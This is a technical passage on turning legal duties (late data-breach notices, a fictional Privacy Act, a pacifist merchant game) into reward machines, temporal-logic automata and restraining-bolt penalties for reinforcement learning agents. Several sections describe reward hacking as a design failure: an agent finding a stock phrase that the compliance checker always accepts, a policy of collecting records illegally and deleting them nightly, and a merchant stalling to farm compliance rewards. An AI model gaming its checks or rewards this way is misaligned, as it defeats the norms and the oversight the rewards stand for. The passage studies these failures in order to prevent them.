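| Run | Return with γ = 1 | Return with γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice at hour 48 | 0 | 0 |
| Notice at hour 94 with reasons | −12 | −11.1 |
| Notice at hour 94 without reasons | −17 | −15.7 |

This is the order Article 33 requires. As with the telephone call in Chisholm's story, no Markovian reward based only on the state of the controller's office could produce it if the office looks the same at hour 48 and at hour 94. If the limit were 96 hours, all three runs would score 0.

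The hourly penalty of 0.1 represents the duty to notify, which continues after the deadline. Article 33 requires a late notice to give reasons for the delay, but a controller that never sends a notice never breaks that rule. Without the hourly penalty, an overdue controller would have no incentive to send one, just as the agent with the one-time penalty had no incentive to refill the medicine cabinet. With the hourly penalty and γ = 0.999, never sending a notice leads to a total discounted penalty of 0.1 / (1 − 0.999) = 100, so any notice is better than none.

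The discount factor has to suit the length of a step. With γ = 0.9, the usual choice in small examples, the penalty of 10 at hour 73 is weighted by 0.9⁷³ at hour 0, so it lowers the return by less than 0.005. An agent would then ignore the data breach if that saved even a trivial amount of effort, at least on the first day.

The three-state machine also needs an external signal that hour 73 has begun, which could come from a timer in the environment. The machine can count the hours itself if the designer replaces Running with 73 states, one for each number of elapsed hours from 0 to 72. Including Clear and Overdue, the machine then has 75 states in total.

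### The extended decision process

To make the reward Markovian again, the designer adds the machine's state to the state of the environment. Each state of the *extended decision process* is a pair (s, u), where s is the state of the office and u the state of the machine. The office changes with the same probabilities as before, and the machine follows its table:

Pr′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = Pr(s, a, s′) if u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)), and 0 otherwise

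R′((s, u), a, (s′, u′)) = R(s, a, s′) + δᵣ(u, L(s, a, s′))

Here L is the labelling function, which reports the events of a step, and R is whatever reward the controller's ordinary work brings.

The best action can now differ between two pairs with the same s. Suppose the controller has finished a notice that contains no reasons. It can send the notice at once, or first spend an hour adding reasons, with a penalty of 0.2 for staff time. Early in Running, sending at once yields a reward of 0 and adding reasons yields −0.2. In Overdue, sending at once yields −5. Adding reasons yields −0.3, ignoring a slight effect of discounting, because the extra hour brings a further penalty of 0.1. The optimal policy is to send the notice at once early in Running and to add the reasons first in Overdue.

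An optimal policy for the extended process is also optimal for the original process with its history-based reward. Neufeld and colleagues credit this notion of equivalence to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove's 1996 paper, and the construction from automata to a 2018 paper by Ronen Brafman, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Fabio Patrizi.

The machine is deterministic, so each history of the office fixes exactly one sequence of machine states. Adding these states to the history changes neither its probability nor its rewards. Any policy, even one that depends on the entire past, therefore has the same expected return in the office process and in the process extended with machine states. The extended process is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which no policy does better than the best memoryless one. So no history-dependent policy in the office can earn more than that memoryless policy.

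The best policy is memoryless only over pairs, so to someone who sees only the office, it appears to use memory. The result also takes the reward as given, so if the penalties rank the runs wrongly, the extended process reproduces the same wrong ranking.

### From a formula to an automaton

Nobody has to draw the automaton by hand if the norm already has a formula in LTLf, the version of linear temporal logic for finite runs. An algorithm can turn any such formula into a finite automaton that accepts exactly the runs of which the formula is true. It works by separating what a formula demands now from what it leaves for later. For "until", the separation is

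(not α until δ) = δ, or else (not α now, and "not α until δ" from the next step on)

In this example, α in the achievement formula is the notice. The automaton is in a *waiting* state until the controller learns of a data breach. It then moves to a *pending* state, in which "not α until δ" is still undecided. If the deadline occurs before a notice, the formula is true and the automaton enters its final state, *violated*. If a notice comes first, this breach can no longer make the formula true, and the automaton returns to waiting. If neither happens at a given step, the same formula must be checked at the next one, so the automaton stays in pending.

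The duty to give reasons can have its own formula, which refers only to events:

eventually (aware and (no notice until (deadline and (no notice until (notice without reasons)))))

Its automaton has one more state, for the period after the deadline and before the notice. Both automata are tiny, but in the worst case the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, so a long and deeply nested legal rule could produce an automaton too large to manage.

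Such an automaton never leaves a final state, because a past violation cannot be undone. Penalizing the agent on every step spent in the final state would therefore continue even after it had made amends, while penalizing it only on entry would let it violate the norm again without penalty. Neufeld and colleagues, who attach penalties to violation formulas in a method called a normative restraining bolt, solve this by resetting the automaton after each violation. It returns to its initial state for punctual and achievement obligations, and to the state it was in just before the violation for maintenance obligations.

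Maintenance obligations need a different reset, as a bank account example from Governatori and colleagues shows. A customer opens an account on day 0 and has a negative balance from day 20 to day 30. If the automaton returns to the pending state after each violation, it detects all 11 days of violation. If it returned to its initial state, it would detect only the first, because it would then wait for the customer to open another account.

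After the penalty at hour 73, the automaton for the notice resets to its initial waiting state and keeps no record of the data breach. This is a problem for a duty that survives its deadline, because on its own the automaton would treat the notice as no longer owed, like the wedding cake. The automaton for the reasons preserves the record, because it is still in the state between the deadline and the notice. If only one data breach is open at a time, the two automata together reach three combinations of states. Either both are waiting (Clear), both are pending (Running), or the notice automaton is waiting while the reasons automaton records that the notice is overdue (Overdue). The hourly charge would need a third formula, with the reset that maintenance obligations use.

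### Learning the second duty without violating the first

*Q-learning* is a common method for finding a good policy by trial and error. The agent keeps an estimate Q of the return it can expect from each action in each state. In the extended process, the estimates are for pairs. After taking action a in (s, u), receiving reward r and arriving in (s′, u′), the agent makes the update

Q(s, u, a) ← Q(s, u, a) + η × [r + γ × max Q(s′, u′, a′) − Q(s, u, a)]

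where the maximum is over the next actions a′, and the learning rate η, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves.

This already works, but the algorithm can learn more from each step. The agent has to discover how the office behaves, but the designer wrote the machine and can give it to the learning algorithm. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' method, each time the agent takes a step in the environment, the algorithm works out the reward and next machine state that would have followed from every possible machine state u, and updates the estimates for all of them.

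Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and η is 0.5. A controller sends a notice without reasons at hour 48. The actual reward is 0, so the estimate for that action in Running stays at 0. The algorithm then consults the machine's table for Overdue, where the same notice would have earned −5, and lowers the action's estimate in Overdue to −2.5. A second punctual notice without reasons lowers it to −3.75. The agent is learning not to omit the reasons from a late notice before it has ever sent one.

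This largely removes one of the difficulties in the example of the bus that almost never breaks down, where the agent was stranded too rarely to learn what to do next. It works because the violation changes only the reward machine's state, not the office. If a missed deadline also brings inspectors into the building, the agent has to encounter them to learn how they react, because a table of rewards doesn't contain that information.

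It also matters here whether the office's state or the reward machine tracks the hour. If the office's state includes the hour, the extra update applies to the pair "hour 48, Overdue", which can never occur, so a learner that keeps a separate estimate for each pair gains nothing from it. If the machine counts the hours, the learner updates its estimates for all 75 machine states from one notice.

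### What the clock costs

A counter from 0 to 72 fits into seven bits, but a table of estimates needs a separate entry for each value. If the office has 1,000 states, the three-state machine gives 3,000 pairs of office and machine states, and the machine with its own clock gives 75,000. A limit of 96 hours would raise this to 99,000. Leaving the clock in the environment doesn't avoid this growth, because the office then needs more states.

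Several norms multiply the numbers. With N automata, the extended process has up to

|S| × |U₁| × |U₂| × … × |Uₙ|

states, where |S| is the number of environment states and the other factors are the sizes of the automata, the last of them being the Nth. Two independent 72-hour clocks in the same office give 5,625,000 combinations and three give about 422 million. The same thing happens with a single norm if several data breaches can be open at once. A machine with one clock would confuse them, because a notice about Monday's breach would also clear Tuesday's. A designer who sets a maximum number of open breaches can provide a clock for each, but if there is no maximum, no finite machine is large enough.

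These are upper limits. Two clocks that always start together always show the same hour, so most of their combinations never occur. A designer can also reduce the number of states by lengthening the steps. With six-hour steps, the clock has 13 states instead of 73, and the penalty for lateness arrives after 13 steps instead of 73, so it is discounted less. But the agent can then act only once every six hours, and the machine cannot distinguish a notice at hour 73 from one at hour 78. That is probably tolerable for most data breaches, but it would not be for a rule with a deadline measured in minutes.

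### Events that someone has to recognise

A reward machine takes events such as "notice with reasons" as input, so a person or program must first detect them. Neufeld and colleagues assume that a labelling function is always available. They concede that this would be a strong assumption in many real problems, and argue that a separate technique, such as object detection in images, could supply the labels. Treating labelling as a separate task is sensible, but for Article 33 much of the difficulty is in assigning the labels correctly.

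The 72-hour clock starts when the controller becomes aware of the data breach, and people can disagree about when that was. An engineer may notice strange traffic on Monday and confirm on Wednesday that someone copied customer records. Often a *processor*, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf, notices first. Article 33 requires the processor to inform the controller without undue delay, but the controller's clock still depends on its own awareness. The event that starts the clock should also occur only if the breach carries enough risk to require a notice. The May draft from the Council of the EU provides for the European Data Protection Board to list circumstances in which a high risk is likely. That list would make the event easier to label.

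Label errors do more damage when they change the machine's state than when they affect only a single reward. Suppose software checks each late notice for genuine reasons. It rejects genuine reasons with probability p and accepts meaningless filler with probability q. The expected penalty at that step is then 5p for genuine reasons and 5(1 − q) for filler, so genuine reasons are better by

5 × (1 − p − q)

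With p and q both at 0.1, the advantage is 4 instead of 5. That is still far more than the 0.3 in reward that the agent loses by writing the reasons, and the designer could restore the original gap by raising the penalty. This calculation assumes that the errors are random. A learning agent may find a stock phrase that the software always accepts, which makes q equal to 1 for that phrase and removes the advantage.

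Suppose that other software watches for the notice and wrongly reports one with probability 0.01 in each hour without a notice. A single false report sends the machine from Running to Clear, where it stays. The probability of no false report in 72 hours is 0.99⁷², or about 0.485. A controller that never notifies anyone therefore escapes every penalty more than half the time, and the expected penalty for missing the deadline falls from 10 to about 4.85. An agent that relies on the machine's state is also misled, because Clear indicates that nothing is left to report.

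One remedy is to keep a probability for each machine state instead of a single state. Suppose a real notice goes out in 2% of hours and the software detects it 99% of the time. When the software reports a notice, the probability that there was one is

(0.99 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 0.67

which is too low to close the case. A second, independent check with the same accuracy would raise it to about 0.995. For Article 33 there is a simpler solution, which is to count a notice only when the authority acknowledges it. Acknowledgement gives the machine a label from the party to whom the controller owes the duty, and the controller's agent has less opportunity to tamper with it.

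If there is no written rule to translate, a designer may try to infer the machine from recorded runs and their rewards. Contrary-to-duty obligations make this harder because careful controllers never use the part of the machine that encodes them. If every recorded notice was on time, the records fit a machine with one state that always gives a reward of 0. Records of late notices with reasons show that lateness is penalized, but not what happens when the reasons are missing. Inferring the deadline also requires examples close to it. If the records contain notices only at hours 48 and 94, every deadline from hour 48 to hour 93 fits them equally well.

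## The unlawfully collected record: duties, compensation and prices

A controller that gives good reasons for a late notice has still sent it late. Some other remedies excuse the violation they follow. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, gives an example from a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian privacy law:

- Section 1 forbids the collection of personal information, unless the collector is acting on a court order that authorises it.
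- Section 2 provides a defence for anyone who destroys illegally collected personal information before accessing it.
- Section 3 forbids the collection of medical information, unless the collector has permission to collect personal information.

The Act defines personal and medical information so that they don't overlap.

Suppose a company without a court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then notices its mistake and destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 then excuses the collection of personal information. But the company never had permission for that collection, so Section 3 still prohibits it from collecting the medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including company lawyers, high court judges and law professors, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

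Let A stand for collecting personal information, B for destroying it unread, C for a court order and D for collecting medical information. The Act sorts situations as follows.

| Situation | Status |
|---|---|
| C | Compliant |
| No C, no A, no D | Compliant |
| No C and no D, but A and then B | Weakly compliant |
| No C, and A without B | Violation |
| No C, and D | Violation |

Governatori calls the duty to destroy the information a *compensatory obligation*. Fulfilling it makes the situation legal again, although less ideal than if the company had never collected the information. Many contrary-to-duty obligations don't compensate in this way. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds one in Article 20 of the Act. If a high-risk AI system breaks the rules, its provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. A recall does not by itself make the earlier sale lawful.

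### A disjunction with an order

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, introduced an operator, ⊗, for duties with remedies. The expression a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory and that b repairs the violation if a fails. O(a) follows from a ⊗ b, and O(b) also follows if ¬a holds. Chains can be longer, so in a ⊗ b ⊗ c the duty c arises when both a and b have failed.

*Sequence Semantics for Norms and Obligations* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2016) points out that if O(a) and O(b) were instead two separate norms, b would be obligatory even for someone who had complied with a, and it would not make up for a violation of a. Read this way, the Privacy Act would require a company with a court order to destroy what the court had allowed it to collect.

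Governatori and Rotolo describe ⊗ as a disjunction in which order matters. In ordinary logic, "a, or if not a then b" is equivalent to "a or b", and so to "b or a". If the remedy b is impossible, a ⊗ b amounts to a alone. If the remedy for failing to do a is not doing a, every possible situation satisfies the norm, so it requires nothing. In *A Reduction in Violation Logic*, Lang (2020) showed that a substantial fragment of the logic of ⊗ can be translated into classical modal logic, but that logic has its own obligation operator, which linear temporal logic lacks.

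### How the translation goes wrong

Engineers have long used temporal logic to check whether a system's possible runs meet a specification, and researchers had begun to apply it to laws and business rules. Governatori doubted that temporal logic suited norms and tested it on the Privacy Act.

The translation reads "obligatory" as "always", so the ban on A becomes "always not A" and permission to do A becomes "eventually A". Translating the remedy as "if always not A, and A, then B" doesn't work, because "always" includes the present step and the condition therefore contradicts itself. Governatori instead defines a ⊗ b as true of a run if a holds at every step, or if a fails at some step and b holds at that step or a later one.

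After some adjustments for the exceptions, the Act can be written as four formulas. In one possible run, there is never a court order, and the company collects both kinds of information at step 1 and destroys the personal information at step 2.

| Formula | Intended meaning | Why it is true at step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| If not C, then (not A ⊗ B) | Without a court order, do not collect personal information, or else destroy it | A occurs and B follows |
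| If C, then eventually A | A court order permits A | C is false |
| If always not A, then always not D | If A is forbidden, so is D | A occurs, so the condition is false |
| If eventually A, then eventually D | If A is permitted, so is D | Both A and D occur |

The formulas are true at every other step too, so the translation classifies the run as compliant. But the medical collection was illegal.

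The third formula makes the ban on medical information depend on whether the company actually collects personal information, rather than on whether it is permitted to, as in the Act. A company that collects personal information unlawfully therefore escapes the ban on medical information.

Governatori suspects that the problem extends beyond temporal logic. If a compensated violation leads to a legal situation, and "permitted" means "true in at least one legal situation", then the violation counts as permitted. He says the paradox is easy to replicate in standard deontic logic but does not work it through, and he leaves a careful analysis of existing deontic logics to later work. The 2016 paper solves the problem by deriving each obligation from a norm, represented by a ⊗ chain, so that a legal outcome after a violation no longer implies that the violation was permitted.

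### Describing the runs instead

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the mistake is reading "obligatory" as "always" and "permitted" as "eventually", which also misdescribed the borrower's permission to take out ten books. They instead leave obligation and permission out of the formulas and describe the runs that comply.

| Runs | Formula |
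|---|---|
| Fully compliant | always (C or (not C and not A and not D)) |
| Weakly compliant | eventually (not C and A), and always (if not C and A, then eventually B), and always (if not C, then not D) |
| Violating | eventually (not C and (D or (A and not eventually B))) |

Every run satisfies exactly one of these formulas. The company's run satisfies the last one, because D occurs without a court order. As the lawyers expected, destroying the personal information does not change this.

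This shows that LTL can separate the lawful runs from the unlawful ones in Governatori's example. Governatori had conceded that his paradox affects one particular translation, and that somebody could work backwards from a list of compliant runs to suitable formulas. He thought this would be useless, because people would have to do the legal reasoning first, and checking the formulas against the runs they came from would always succeed.

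The charge of circularity seems too strong. Alechina and colleagues wrote their formulas from the Act, and an engineer could use them to test a new database whose behaviour nobody has classified. The point about legal reasoning is stronger. Section 3 refers to a permission, but the formulas replace that permission with the court order that currently creates it. If parliament amended Section 1 to allow collection with consent, Section 3 would automatically allow medical collection with consent, but the engineer would have to rewrite all three formulas.

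The formulas also require destruction only "eventually". Alechina and colleagues acknowledge that a real law would set a time limit, since otherwise a company could postpone the destruction indefinitely without breaking the rule on any particular day. They add that B would be better expressed as "not accessed until destroyed", which fails as soon as someone opens the file.

### A duty with a remedy, or a choice with a price

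The weakly compliant runs raise a further question, which is whether the company has done anything wrong. Compare two rules for a company without a court order:

- Do not collect personal information; if you do, destroy it unread.
- Either do not collect personal information, or destroy it unread.

A company that collects the information and keeps it violates both rules. If the company destroys the information after collecting it, it has still violated the first rule's ban, though it has made amends, but it has complied with the second rule by taking one of two options.

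A single formula for acceptable runs cannot preserve this difference. Neufeld and colleagues prove that requiring full compliance makes the remedy redundant, while accepting weak compliance generally makes the ban redundant. They consider weak compliance adequate for the Privacy Act, which excuses the violation, but not for Forrester's puzzle, where a duty to murder gently does not make murder permissible.

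Rewards can express this distinction because they allow more than two grades. Suppose the state shows whether the company holds an illegal record, and there is no discounting.

| Run without a court order | Either option is fine | Ban with a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No collection | 0 | 0 |
| Collection, then destruction | 0 | −4 |
| Collection, record kept | −10 | −10 |

A penalty of 4 for collecting and a further 6 for ending the run with the record can produce the last column, which ranks the three runs as the ban and the remedy require. The middle column gives the company no reason to avoid collecting, provided it gets rid of the record afterwards.

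The ranking holds only if nothing else affects the reward. Suppose personal records arrive mixed with harmless data, and filtering them out in advance lowers the reward by 6, a loss the company avoids by collecting everything. If we score filtering as 0, collecting everything and deleting the personal records unread yields 6 − 4 = 2, and collecting and keeping them yields 6 − 10 = −4. The best policy is therefore to collect illegally every day and delete the records every evening, which always fulfils the contrary-to-duty obligation while violating the primary one. A penalty of 7 for collecting would make filtering the better choice, unless filtering lowered the reward by more than 7.

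In *Prices and Sanctions*, Cooter (1984) defines a price as a payment for doing something permitted and a sanction as a detriment imposed for doing something forbidden. Cooter recommended sanctions where lawmakers know what conduct they want but cannot measure the harm done by departures from it, and prices where they can measure the harm but do not know how much of the activity is desirable. By that test, the Privacy Act calls for a sanction, because lawmakers want no unauthorised collection and the harm would be hard to measure. The designer of a reward still has to choose a figure, and −4 has the same effect on a learning agent whether the designer thinks of it as a sanction or a price.

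For people, the difference may matter more. Mark Migotti, in *Paying a Price, Facing a Fine, Counting the Cost*, argues that penalties are not prices, even though both attach costs to actions. Nance (1997), in *Guidance Rules and Enforcement Rules*, complains that conventional law and economics overlooks such distinctions because it relies on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", a figure who cares about the law only for its material consequences. An agent trained purely to maximise reward is close to the bad man by design.

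### The late parents of Haifa

A field study of Israeli day-care centres is the best-known evidence that a fine can work like a price. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private centres in Haifa for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parent was late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six randomly chosen centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then about $2.70, for delays of ten minutes or more. The other four were controls. The fine ended at the start of week 17.

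| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say that they cannot decide between them from their data. One is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not specify a consequence for lateness, so they might have feared something serious, such as the exclusion of their child. The fine suggested that the worst consequence was a payment of 10 shekels. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they should not exploit, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. The service was fairly cheap, since a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour.

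*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), an 18-week follow-up by the same researchers with ten centres, found a similar pattern. Lateness increased under the fine and again after its removal. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by contrast, online survey participants presented with the situation predicted that a fine would reduce their own lateness. These predictions are weaker evidence than what parents did, but they are a reason not to expect every small fine to backfire.

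A standard reinforcement learning agent should not react as the Haifa parents did. If a designer adds a penalty for lateness and changes nothing else, each policy's value falls in proportion to how often it leads to lateness, so the new optimal policy is late no more often than the old one. The agent has no unwritten contract to reinterpret and no sense of obligation that the penalty could displace. But rewards are its only reason to be punctual, so it will be late whenever lateness gains more reward than the penalty takes away.

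### Making the ban harder to buy off

The obvious remedy is a larger penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini agree that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, and in a decision process with bounded gains, a penalty greater than the largest possible gain makes violating the norm with certainty unprofitable. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that, for limits on accumulated costs, a finite penalty guarantees compliance if it exceeds a threshold that depends on the return at stake. When the limit applies to the probability of exceeding a given cost, the guaranteed threshold is inversely proportional to the probability allowed, so it is ten times higher for one failure in a thousand than for one in a hundred.

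No finite penalty covers every possible risk. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building rules into the architecture of AI agents, gives a short counterexample. A risky action gains G if all goes well, but with probability ε it leads to a violation and a penalty of M. It is better than doing nothing, which gains 0, if

(1 − ε)G − εM > 0, or equivalently ε < G / (G + M)

With G = 6 and M = 594, an agent takes the risk if the chance of a violation is below 1%. Multiplying the penalty by about ten lowers the threshold to 0.1%, but the agent will still accept a small enough risk, whatever the finite penalty.

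The form of the penalty also affects whether an agent stays within a limit. Suppose an agent gains 6 for each unit by which it exceeds the limit, and the penalty is ρ times the square of the excess. The agent does best with an excess of 3/ρ. Raising ρ from 3 to 300 reduces the excess from 1 to 0.01, but no finite ρ reduces it to zero, because the penalty is almost flat near the limit. A penalty of ρ times the excess eliminates the excess once ρ is above 6. *CSPO* (2026) states more generally that smooth penalties typically match a constraint exactly only as ρ goes to infinity, while certain penalties with a kink can do so at a finite ρ under further conditions. It also warns that large penalties can make learning less stable and agents too cautious.

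A larger penalty for collecting a record also gives a company no reason to destroy one it already has, just as the one-time penalty for the empty medicine cabinet gave no reason to refill it. The designer must set a separate penalty for keeping the record.

A *hard constraint* removes the forbidden action from the agent's choices instead of lowering its reward. In the *SARC* example, the agent may never choose the risky action, whatever the value of G. In the Privacy Act example, software could block every collection that lacks a court order. But the company might still acquire an illegal record through a faulty label or by buying another firm's database, and a constraint on collection doesn't determine what must happen to that record. The designer needs a second constraint that requires the company to destroy such a record in any state where it holds one. Merging the two into one constraint,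 "never collect and keep", would again leave the company free to choose between not collecting a record and destroying it after collection.

Strict priority avoids both the price and the need to block actions. A lexicographic order compares policies first by how well they respect the ban, then by how well they carry out the remedy, and only then by cost. No saving on filters could justify an illegal collection, and a company with an illegal record would still have a reason to destroy it. The drawback is that when nobody can reduce the risk of a violation to zero, the company would have to buy a better filter at any price, even if it only lowered the chance of an accidental collection from one in a million to one in two million.

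## The merchant and the bandits: temporal-logic penalties for each norm

Numerical penalties kept the ban on collecting records distinct from its remedy, but a single formula for acceptable behaviour could not. Researchers at the Vienna University of Technology (TU Wien) have tried both approaches in a small computer game about a travelling merchant. In 2022 they used one formula for all the norms, and in 2024 they gave each norm its own penalty. In 2025 they added an algorithm that computes the penalties from a ranking of the norms.

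The merchant crosses a forest on a grid, from its home to a market on the far side. On the way it can collect wood from trees and ore from rocks. It earns a reward for each resource it gathers and another for each one it delivers. Some cells are dangerous areas, where bandits attack. The merchant can end an attack by fighting, or by negotiating and unloading all its goods for the bandits. Trying to escape always fails in the experiments and leaves the merchant injured and still under attack. Without any norms, the best policy is to take the route with the most resources and fight in the dangerous areas along it.

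Two norms make the merchant a pacifist. It ought not to enter dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it ought to hand over its goods. The second norm is a contrary-to-duty obligation, and obeying it means losing the reward for delivering the goods.

### One formula for both norms

The 2022 paper by Neufeld and colleagues contains the argument, described earlier, that no LTL operator can mean "ought". That argument depends on negation turning an obligation into a permission, as it does in deontic logic, but picking out the compliant runs doesn't require this. The formula "always, if q then p" is true of exactly the runs that comply with O(p|q). Its negation, "eventually, q and not p", describes a violation and doesn't have to express a permission.

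When the norms include a contrary-to-duty obligation, there are two ways to define compliant runs. A run is *fully compliant* if it violates no norm. It is *weakly compliant* if, for every obligation it violates, it complies with another obligation whose condition is exactly that violation. Each definition makes one of the merchant's norms redundant, by the result mentioned earlier for the Privacy Act.

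A merchant who obeys the ban on dangerous areas is never in danger, so the duty to hand over the goods never applies and the merchant can't violate it. The runs that comply with the ban are therefore exactly those that comply with both norms.

Under weak compliance, the ban makes no difference. In every weakly compliant run, the merchant either stays out of danger or hands over its goods, so it obeys the duty to hand them over. Conversely, every run that obeys this duty is weakly compliant, because handing over the goods makes up for entering the dangerous area. The proof assumes that no other norm depends on the ban being in force, and that the duty to hand over the goods has no contrary-to-duty obligation of its own. If a merchant who refused had to pay a fine, the ban would matter, because entering, refusing and paying would be weakly compliant without the ban but not with all three norms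 in place.

Both definitions fail on the map. The merchant can't leave its home area without crossing a dangerous one, so the formula for full compliance, "always not in danger", keeps it there. For weak compliance, Neufeld and colleagues deleted the ban and used the formula "always, if in danger, then carrying goods now and carrying nothing at the next step". The best path under this formula leads through both dangerous areas. Read literally, the formula also forbids the merchant to enter a dangerous area empty-handed, since it would have nothing to hand over. This is because the formula refers only to states, so it has to describe unloading by its effect.

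Neufeld and colleagues chose these paths by hand as the best ones that satisfy each formula, because the software for enforcing the formulas was still under development. The failures therefore come from the formulas, not from poor training.

An earlier tool of theirs, the *normative supervisor*, did produce the right behaviour. At each step it uses a theorem prover to find the actions that comply with the norms, and if there are none, it allows those that violate the norms least. The merchant then obeys the ban when it can and otherwise hands over its goods. But running the prover at every step slows the agent down, and the supervisor can't plan ahead to avoid situations in which every action violates a norm.

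### The restraining bolt

The researchers then turned to restraining bolts, a technique from work on safe reinforcement learning named after the *Star Wars* device that limits what a droid can do. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) defines a bolt as a list of LTLf formulas, each with its own reward. The agent still earns the rewards of its original task, and it also earns a formula's reward whenever the run so far makes that formula true. The bolt also gives the agent the current state of each formula's automaton, which produces an extended decision process like the one for the late data-breach notice.

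The agent and the bolt can use different information. In one example, a robot serving drinks and snacks at a party observes the positions of people and objects, but not anyone's age or what each guest has already received. The bolt has this information and rewards the robot for serving each guest exactly one drink and one snack, without serving alcohol to minors. In another example, an agent plays *Breakout*, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against bricks, and the bolt requires the agent to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. The same bolt worked for a paddle that could only move and for one that could also shoot, though the two agents learned different policies.

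De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the agent can learn an optimal policy using only its own observations and the automaton states. One step of the proof requires that the bolt's extra information not help predict what happens next once those observations and states are known, but the paper doesn't state this as an assumption. If the party robot could not tell guests apart, a hidden fact such as a guest's age could break this condition, and the robot might do better by remembering earlier encounters. The merchant's own state includes every fact that its norms mention, so the problem doesn't arise there.

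A bolt suits contrary-to-duty obligations because its formulas are separate. According to the Robohub article, a designer can assign one reward to the primary obligation and another to the obligation that follows its violation.

### Why rewarding compliance fails

*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) shows that using a bolt to reward an agent for compliance can go wrong when a norm is conditional. Suppose the merchant must not cut wood. The formula "always, if at a tree, then do not extract" is true of any run in which the merchant has not yet reached a tree. The merchant collects the reward at every step until then, so a longer run earns more. In the paper's experiments, the merchant prolonged its runs in this way and got stuck in cycles.

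The example uses a small map with one dangerous area, one tree and one rock. The merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for delivering it, and the bolt adds r points at every step that complies with the ban on cutting wood. The merchant starts in the dangerous area and can choose from three policies.

- *Comply*: fight the bandits, extract the ore and deliver it. The value is 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹).
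- *Violate*: do the same, but also cut and deliver the wood. The value is 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴.
- *Stall*: stay in the dangerous area and keep trying to escape until the injuries reach their limit after 15 attempts, which costs 50 points. The value is r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵.

Complying is better than violating only if

r > 50 + 100γ⁶

and better than stalling only if

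r < (50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵) / (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

With γ = 0.9, r must be above 103.14 and below 59.99, which is impossible. A reward large enough to protect the tree also makes the merchant give up trading. A lower discount factor can help. With γ = 0.8, r = 78 satisfies both conditions. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that the designer may already have tuned the discount factor to the agent's main task.

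Both limits on r depend on simplifications. Removing these narrows the gap between the limits, but still no value of r works. The upper limit is too high because the merchant doesn't have to stall until the end. If its state includes its injuries, and these carry no penalty until they reach their limit, it can waste a few turns and then make the same lawful trip. That is better than setting off at once if r is above about 21.6. The lower limit assumes that cutting wood forfeits the reward for only one step. But after a violation, the automaton for an "always" formula never returns to its accepting state unless something resets it. The merchant would then lose the reward for the rest of the trip, so r would only have to be above about 22.0.

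### A penalty for each violation

The 2024 paper's solution, the normative restraining bolt, punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance. It attaches a negative reward to each norm's *violation specification*, the kind of formula used for the data-breach notice. The values in the small example with γ = 0.9 show this difference.

| Policy | Reward of r for each compliant step | Penalty of x for cutting wood |
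|---|---|---|
| Comply | 75.4 + 6.51r | 75.4 |
| Violate | 143.0 + 5.86r | 143.0 − 0.66x |
| Stall | −10.3 + 7.94r | −10.3 |

With the penalty, complying is the best of the three policies for every x above 103.14, with no upper limit. Stalling no longer earns anything, because a step on which no norm applies leaves the reward unchanged.

The approach follows an idea the logician Alan Ross Anderson published in 1958. Anderson defined "p is obligatory" to mean that, necessarily, a sanction follows if p is false. Neufeld and colleagues turn the sanction into a number and give each norm its own. Separate numbers are essential for contrary-to-duty obligations. If all violations led to a single sanction, a merchant in a dangerous area would already have incurred it and would have no further reason to hand over its goods.

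The pacifist merchant's bolt contains two formulas:

- "eventually, in danger", with a penalty of 5;
- "eventually, in danger and under attack and not unloading", with a penalty of 120.

The automata read the merchant's action as well as the labels of its state, so the formula can now refer to unloading directly. Fighting and trying to escape both incur the penalty of 120, and only handing over the goods avoids it.

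The automaton resets after each violation, as it did for the data-breach notice, so the merchant still has a reason to avoid the second dangerous area after entering the first.

Neufeld and colleagues compare the reset for maintenance obligations to a method in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018). In that method, a robot can suspend a norm for one step. It then receives a penalty proportional to the norm's weight, and the norm's automaton stays in its current state for that step. The paper's example is a vacuum-cleaning robot with a weight of 1 for keeping rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for keeping humans from injury. This robot plans with a model of its environment, whereas the merchant learns by trial and error.

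After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant hands over its goods in the first dangerous area and goes around the second, although the route through the second offers more resources. Neither of the 2022 formulas produces this path. The penalties were only part of what got the merchant out of its home area. The researchers also configured the game to keep it moving towards the market, since otherwise it could get trapped around its home.

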